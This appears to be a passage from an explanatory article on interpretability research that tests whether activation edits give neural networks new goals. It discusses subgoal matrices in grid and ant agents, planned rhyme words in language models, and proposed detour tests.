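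Stepping on a colour out of turn ends the trial in failure, so the other colours are obstacles just as walls are, and many trips need a detour. For example, if the first target is four squares away along a row at the start of a trial in the grid, four walls and seven other colours lie at random among the other 47 squares. The chance that at least one of them is on the three squares in between is about 56%.

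The model has to infer where an agent is heading. The researchers trained probes to read the current subgoal (the next stage of the task) from the transformer's activations. Probe accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network, while random guessing among the four subgoals would give 25%. Some errors are unavoidable because an agent's first few steps may lead toward several colours at once.

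### One matrix for each subgoal

At each step, the edit changes the activations halfway through the network:

e → e + Ue

Here e is a list of 256 activations, and each subgoal has its own 256×256 matrix U. For the ant, a subgoal is a single colour. In the grid, it is a fixed pair of colours to visit in order.

An offset, like the one in the key-collecting network, adds the same numbers every time. What U adds depends on e, which changes as the agent moves. A toy version with three activations shows the difference. Let e = (r, b, m), where r and b are how many squares to the right the red and blue squares lie, with negative numbers for the left. The agent steps right if m is positive and left if m is negative. The matrix for blue copies b into the third place, so that Ue = (0, 0, b):

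- If blue is three squares to the right and red is one to the left, (−1, 3, 0) becomes (−1, 3, 3), and the agent steps right.
- If blue is two squares to the left and red is two to the right, (2, −2, 0) becomes (2, −2, −2), and the agent steps left.

The same matrix steers the agent toward blue in both cases. If the agent overshoots, b changes sign and the agent turns back. An offset that added 3 to m would send the agent right in both cases.

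This toy agent would still walk into a wall between it and blue. But if b measured which way the shortest open path to blue begins, the same matrix would take the agent around the wall. Whether the edited agent can make a detour therefore depends not just on the equation but also on what the earlier layers compute about the layout and how the later layers use the result.

The pairs of colours in the grid illustrate how much the frozen network contributes. The same matrix for the pair 0–1 has to take the agent to colour 0 and then to colour 1. The picture of the grid doesn't show which colours the agent has already visited, so the network must be using its earlier observations to change destination.

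To train the matrices, the researchers froze the base model and adjusted each U until the edited model's predictions matched the moves of expert agents heading for that subgoal. Every step had to be labeled with the expert's current subgoal. In the grid, the experts followed shortest paths calculated by a program. The ant's expert was a separately trained agent that received the direction of the shortest path as an extra input.

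### Longer tasks in new orders

The test tasks were longer than the training tasks and put the subgoals in new orders:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grid task | Three pairs of colours, in 16 different orders | Six pairs, in one new order |
| Ant task | Three colours, in 16 different orders | Four colours, in one new order |
| Positions of colours, walls and agent | Random in every trial | Random in every trial |
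| Number of walls | Four in the grid, one for the ant | The same |

The test orders were chosen so that no training task contains any of the five changes from one pair to the next in the grid test or any of the three changes of colour in the ant test.

A trial counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole sequence. Kobayashi and colleagues report a high success rate when they switched on the right matrices in the right order, without retraining the base model. They estimate that the unedited model would complete such a task by chance about once in a million attempts.

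Completing the whole sequence in the grid test is hard because the agent must reach twelve colours within 100 steps. If its chances of reaching each colour were equal and independent, it would have to reach each one about 94% of the time to succeed in half of its trials. The shortest route through twelve randomly placed colours averages about 56 steps, not counting detours, so an agent that wandered much would run out of time. The step limit restricts path length only roughly, though, and the researchers did not compare the edited agent's paths with the shortest open ones.

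The one-in-a-million figure mostly reflects how unlikely the model is to choose six subgoals in an unfamiliar order, so it isn't the unedited baseline a detour test needs. A more useful baseline would be how often the unedited model reaches a colour it is already heading for. For the ant, the experts' own success rate of about 70% on the test tasks is a rough guide. An edited ant that failed three times in ten would be doing as well as the experts it learned from.

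The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, in both worlds and in base models of several depths. Probes could still read the subgoal close to the final layer, but matrices inserted there gave less control. The researchers suggest that the layers after the middle gradually turn a subgoal into individual moves. In the Sokoban networks, by contrast, the most reliable edits set the next move just before the network acted. If the matrices only chose the next move, they should not have needed so many layers after them.

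The researchers shuffled the colours in every trial, much as the objects were shuffled in the key-collecting study, so neither a push in a fixed direction nor a pull towards a fixed place can explain these results.

A false belief about location is also a poor explanation, because the model's observations include each colour's location and the matrix contains no position that could replace the observed one. The edit may instead change the model's guess about which subgoal the predicted agent has. That guess is a belief about another agent when the model is only predicting, but it functions as a goal once the model's predictions control the ant, because there is then no other agent for the guess to be wrong about.

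### Stopping at a reached subgoal

In these tests, the experimenters also decided when to change matrices. They switched as soon as the agent reached its subgoal, so nobody saw whether it would have stayed there.

In a later version, a second network learns without labels to produce the matrices and to decide when to replace them. At each step it computes a number between 0 and 1. A value near 0 keeps the current matrix, and a value near 1 replaces it. After training, the number was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it rose to 1 when the agent's subgoal changed. During training, the second network could look ahead in the recorded journey to choose a matrix, but it used only the past to decide when to switch. The base model's activations up to that point must therefore contain enough information to tell that a subgoal is finished.

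But the second network, which the experimenters added, detects the arrival. The experts whose journeys it learned from also went straight on to their next subgoal. To find out what the edited model does on arrival, an experimenter could leave the matrix for blue switched on after the ant reaches blue, and let the trial continue whatever colour the ant steps on next. If the ant stayed near blue or kept coming back, that would be good evidence that the matrix specifies a goal. If it walked off to another colour, the matrix might specify only a trip to blue.

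The researchers also used the second network to change the ant's target partway through a trip. They took the codes that this network had turned into matrices during visits to a colour, and reused them in other layouts. When they switched on a code for blue at step 30, ants that had been heading elsewhere corrected their course, and some doubled back. The share that reached blue rose from 23% to 36%. In a second test, they used the code for colour 1 when the ant had just reached colour 0. This raised the share of ants that went to colour 1 next from 10% to 24%, although no training task had that order.

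Both increases are modest. The codes came from random samples, and some may have had little to do with the colour the ant happened to visit, so the figures probably understate what a well-chosen edit can do. Even so, a mid-course change seems much harder than following the right matrix from the start.

### Was the flexibility trained into the edit?

Kobayashi and colleagues trained each matrix to reproduce experts' shortest paths around walls in many different layouts. The edited agent's detours might therefore come from this training rather than from a route-finding ability that the frozen model already had. Mini and colleagues' edit to the maze-solving network involved no such training, because they set a single activation by hand.

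The matrices are also large enough to learn a good deal. In the grid, the researchers limited each one to rank 16, so Ue depends on only 16 weighted sums of the activations, but specifying such a matrix still takes about 8,000 numbers. The ant's matrices had no such limit and contain 65,536 numbers.

*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) shows that an edit fitted to behaviour can change an agent's preference between routes nearly as much as retraining does. In its grid world, a frozen policy took the top route with a probability of 0.43. The fitted edit raised this to 0.82, while fine-tuning, which changes the network's own parameters, raised it to 0.86. A random edit gave 0.45. The edited agent remained efficient, as its average path grew only from 4.36 to 4.54 steps.

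The problem is worse if the edit can change at each step. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a separate steering policy alters selected features inside a frozen robot controller at every step. If robots under such an edit got around a new obstacle, the steering policy might have produced the detour, rather than the frozen controller. Kobayashi and colleagues' labelled matrices at least stay fixed until the subgoal changes.

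The frozen model probably does most of the route-finding. A fixed matrix has no memory and takes the same weighted sums of the activations at every step. It can't search a layout for an open path, so the layers before or after it have to do that. The matrices also worked better on the new tasks when the base model had trained for longer, even though the researchers trained the matrices in the same way. The ant's doubling back is also hard to attribute to imitation, because the experts in the training data rarely turned away from one colour to seek another.

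None of this shows that the matrix only selects a destination. Training could have tuned it to make the later layers give more weight to walls, for example, or to correct mistakes the base model would otherwise make. Arghal and colleagues copied one layer's activations in a language model, without training the edit, and this never changed the model's move. Their model was far larger and of a different kind, so the comparison is loose, but their result is a reason not to assume that an untrained edit would have worked here.

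As with the extreme edits to the key-collecting network, this matters for the claim that the edit gave a new goal to an agent that could already navigate, though it matters little if we only want to know what the edited agent pursues now.

New layouts alone do not settle that claim. Nearly every complete layout in the test was new because the colours greatly increase the number of possible layouts, and this rules out memorised routes. But there are only 211,876 ways to place four walls in the grid, and the base model trained on about 262 million journeys. If each journey had its own random layout, every wall pattern appeared about 1,200 times in training. Four walls are also too few to build the five-wall pocket from the 5×5 grid, so an agent that heads for its colour and steps around obstacles might do well in most trials.

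Three further tests would help:

- **Matrices trained without detours.** The base model would train on all layouts as before, but the matrices would learn only from trips where nothing blocked the direct path. If the edited agent then went around obstacles, that ability could not have come from the matrices' training.
- **Wall patterns absent from all training.** The experimenter could leave pockets out of both stages of training and then put a target behind one. Success would show that the agent had not just learned how to deal with familiar walls, although it would not show which part of the system had found the way.
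- **A wall added in mid-walk.** Neither the model nor the matrices ever trained on a wall that appeared during a trial. The model also uses the past, so its record would now show an agent that had set off toward a dead end, which no expert in the grid would do. It might take this as a sign that the agent wanted some other colour. The matrix would have to keep it heading for the original one.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran none of these tests. In their own tests, they placed walls at random, as in training, and left them in place for the whole trial. They named each target in advance and varied the routes to it extensively, which is strong evidence of equifinality, but they never closed a route after the agent had set off.

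The last two tests would also need a baseline from the unedited model, which has no fixed goal. An expert could make the first few moves toward blue, so that the model can infer the destination, and then hand control to the model. The experimenter would add the same wall and count how often the model still reached blue.

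## A language model given a different rhyme word to reach

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line is like a destination, and the words before it are the route. Kobayashi and colleagues had to train a matrix for each destination. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, changed the destination of Claude 3.5 Haiku using components it was already using. The researchers work at Anthropic, which made the model.

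A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. To rhyme, it could improvise, writing most of the line with no particular ending in view and then picking a word that rhymes. Or it could choose the last word first and write toward it. An experimenter can change the planned ending in advance only if the model works the second way.

### Choosing the last word first

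Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how the model produced this line, they used a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate part of the model using 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is inactive most of the time and often responds to something recognisable, such as a particular word or sound.

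Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line. The researchers traced the source of the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted other features that are active before phrases such as "like a".

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may plan some endings and improvise others.

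### Replacing "rabbit" with "green"

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model switched to "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "His hunger was a powerful habit". The model showed plasticity because it still rhymed with "grab it" after the edit. This edit resembles the one that closed a Sokoban player's short route, because it removed one way of reaching the goal without changing the goal.

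In a second edit, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a separate poem. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the first line gave the model no reason to end on it. They then had the model write the whole second line again, with 500 samples per experiment, and found that it restructured the line to end on a word that matched the edit.

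They also added "green" or "rabbit" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. That would be 35 out of 50 if they tried both words on every poem. One of the poems begins with a silver moon casting its gentle light, and the unedited model's next line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

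The model reached the same word from different first lines and through different wording, which is equifinality toward an edited target. But the published examples are less impressive when read together. In three of the four lines that end in "green", the word before it is "and", as in "who tried to be helpful and green". English lets a writer add "and green" after almost any adjective, so ending a line this way needs very little preparation. One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the 70% may include near-synonyms, and the feature may specify a kind of animal rather than a word.

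### Is the edit only a push toward one word?

In the published examples, "green" appears once, at the end of the line. This rules out the explanation that the edit just makes "green" more likely at every position, much as agent A moves right on every square. If "green" had a 70% chance at each position in an eight-word line, the average line would contain it more than five times.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the same edit at different tokens, one at a time, and measured how the model's prediction for the last word changed. Only the edit at the line break had any effect. This is further evidence that the "green" feature didn't simply raise the word's probability directly. If it had, adding it near the end of the line should have worked at least as well as adding it several words earlier.

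It is harder to rule out the possibility that the edit makes everything connected with green more likely, including "meadow" and "verdant". "Green" might then come at the end of the line simply because it fits best there. The examples can't settle this, because words that prepare for "green" are often words people associate with it.

In some smaller models, this kind of edit makes the model write the added word without changing the rhyme at the end of the line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar edit on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added one for "around" at the line break. "Around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, compared with none without the edit, but the rhyme about six words later did not change to match. A typical line was "Around the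 town, she went about", which starts with the added word and ends with the poem's original rhyme.

Among lines that did not contain "around", Jacopin found 17 that ended in a rhyme for it without the edit and none with it. Counting all lines would have made the edit look like a small success, because the number of rhyming endings rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some of those lines opened with "around" and repeated it at the end.

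These results don't show that the original edit was also a push. Jacopin used much smaller models than Claude 3.5 Haiku and chose features that directly promote a rhyme word. This method could favour features that make the model output the word at once. Jacopin also points out that Lindsey and colleagues didn't report the strength of their edit or a baseline probability, which makes their experiment hard to reproduce.

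### Do the middle words lead to the new ending?

Maar and colleagues found a way to test whether the middle words form a route. They studied 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and changed the rhyme by adding a list of numbers to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. To move a poem from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", for example, they calculated:

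edit = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ain" lines − average activations for "-ick" lines)

Most of the edited models reached the new rhyme about as often as the unedited models reached the original one. The exceptions were the models that were worst at rhyming. A detour test needs the unedited rate as its baseline.

The researchers then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model supply the last word again. In one poem, the unedited second line was "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and the edited one was "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Deleting the first line also removed the edit, so only the remaining words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. For edited lines, the models supplied a word with the new rhyme about as often as they supplied one with the original rhyme for unedited lines, and the unedited rate was above chance in every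 model. So the words written under the edit partly set up the new ending.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) got a more negative result with Qwen-3 models. They reversed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted the rhyme features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models reached the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, while the best unedited model rhymed in about 60%. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers edited only couplets that the unedited model had rhymed.

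Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from lines written with the edit and from lines written without it, and had the edited model finish both. The model was equally likely to reach the new rhyme in either case. If it had been writing toward the new rhyme, the lines written with the edit should have made that rhyme more likely. They concluded that these models do little to prepare a line for its ending.

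The two findings are compatible. Maar and colleagues removed the edit before the model chose its last word, so even a small effect of the middle words could show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the edit on, and it may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme from either line. A rhyme is also a broader target than a single word such as "green", since far more ordinary lines can end in one of a dozen words than in one particular word.

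The edit may also change only the last few words of the line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the edit's effect in four couplets to two attention heads, which mainly influenced the model's choices toward the end of the second line. In one couplet, "And stood for years, enduring every trick" became "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain", with the first five words unchanged.

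The clearest evidence that an edit changes an earlier word to suit a later one comes from tests in which the earlier word is just the article before a noun. Maar and colleagues edited models at the end of a question so that the answer changed, for instance, from "eye" to "heart". In all 23 models, edits toward a noun beginning with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common. This is hard to explain by association, because "a" is no more related in meaning to "heart" than "an" is.

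### Repeating the edit on other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, so researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the original edit. They have instead looked for open models in which changing the state at the line break changes the rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at the line break from one run into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line rhymed with the last word from the run that supplied the activations in 63% of samples at the best layer. In every other model, the copying had little or no effect. The Gemma result comes from five pairs of lines, but Maar and colleagues independently found that editing activations at the line break worked well in this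 model and in Gemma 2 9B.

Probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in several of the models where copying those activations failed to change the rhyme. The models didn't depend on that information. They attended instead to the last word of the first line, and copying the activations at that word changed the rhyme in most of them.

Jacopin obtained a similar result in Gemma 2 2B without using features. Copying the whole state at the line break, at every layer, produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying. This difference could easily be due to chance.

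Editing the last word of the first line looks like a belief edit. If an experimenter replaces a model's record of the word "fright" with "fear", the model can go on rhyming and end with "hoped that someone would appear". It has a false record of the word it is rhyming with, but its goal of rhyming has not changed. The line-break edit in Gemma-3-27B is less clear, because the copied state could hold either a record of the old sound or a choice of the new one. The "green" edit is the hardest to explain as a false record, because it specified a word and the resulting lines no longer rhymed.

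### Blocking the line after the edit

In the original experiment, the model could write any line that reached the new ending. To test plasticity, an experimenter would add "green" at the line break and then force the second line to begin with "His hunger was like a", which suits an animal better than a colour. The model's state at the line break depends only on the text before it, so the forced words can't change it, and they act as an obstacle that appears after the agent has set off.

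Three invented lines show what might happen:

- "His hunger was like a green and starving rabbit" would suggest a push toward the word, which comes out at the first opportunity.
- "His hunger was like a starving green" reaches the target but ignores the obstacle, like an agent that walks through a wall. The score therefore has to include whether the line makes sense.
- "His hunger was like a goat's when the fields turn green" would be a successful detour.

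The experimenter could instead forbid a word by setting its probability to zero at every step. The best word to forbid would be "and", since three of the four published "green" lines relied on it. Forbidding "green" itself would test what the model does when its target is removed, like taking the food away from a stimulated rat. If the model switched to "emerald", it would be pursuing the colour rather than the word.

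As a baseline, the experimenter could give the unedited model the same opening and forbidden word and ask it to end the line with "green". The obstacle also has to come where the plan affects the writing. If a model only starts preparing for the rhyme three words from the end, as the Gemma 2 9B example suggests, forcing the opening would not obstruct its plan.

None of these studies combined an edited ending with an unsuitable opening or a forbidden word, but some contain parts of such a test. The prompts Ma and Rui list include the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". These words fit either rhyme, so they are not an obstacle. Hanna and Ameisen came closer by having the edited model finish lines written without the edit. It reached the new rhyme as often as it did from its own lines, which is some evidence of equifinality. But it had only one word left to write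 and many acceptable choices, so it did not have to find a new route.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested unedited models with the wrong article before a noun. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", but the model would be given "a" instead of "an". Models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun in over 80% of cases after the right article, but even the best models produced it in only 30% to 40% of cases after the wrong one, where it was ungrammatical. A test should not require an edited model to exceed that lower rate.

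A similar test with numbers shows that a more capable model can do worse. The models had to say how many animals remained after some had left, and the experimenters supplied a verb that didn't agree with the right number. Small models still gave the right number and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The two largest models more often changed the number to fit the verb. They were always right when given the correct verb, so they could do the subtraction but gave more weight to grammar. A large edited model that missed "green" after a forced opening might likewise be keeping the sentence grammatical, so its failure would not show that the edit had left the model's target unchanged.

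### Agents that use tools

No 2026 experiment appears to have edited a tool-using language model toward a new target and then blocked a route to it, for example by making a tool fail.

Two studies combined an internal edit with a failure but did not change the target. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) compared a model's activations after a tool had returned corrupted results with its activations in correct runs. Starting at the first tool result, it then added or subtracted the difference, testing three models on the same 100 problems. The edit acted on the state that a bad result produces in the model, and the problem stayed the same.

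*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes more than 40 real-world trials of a model that navigates by following instructions. When an operator noticed that the model was stuck in a loop or had committed to a wrong choice, the operator applied an edit that made it reason before continuing. The success rate was 74.4% with the edit and 37.2% without it. The edit helped the model get back on course to its assigned destination.

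A detour test of a tool-using agent would have to account for the agent's written instructions. Suppose an edit makes an agent look for a train when it was instructed to find a flight, and the train-booking tool then fails. If the error message prompts the agent to reread its instructions and it returns to flights, the edit may have worn off, or it may never have changed more than the first choice of tool. Repeating the trial with a tool that works but takes equally long would help to show whether the failure itself, rather than the time it took, caused the return to flights.
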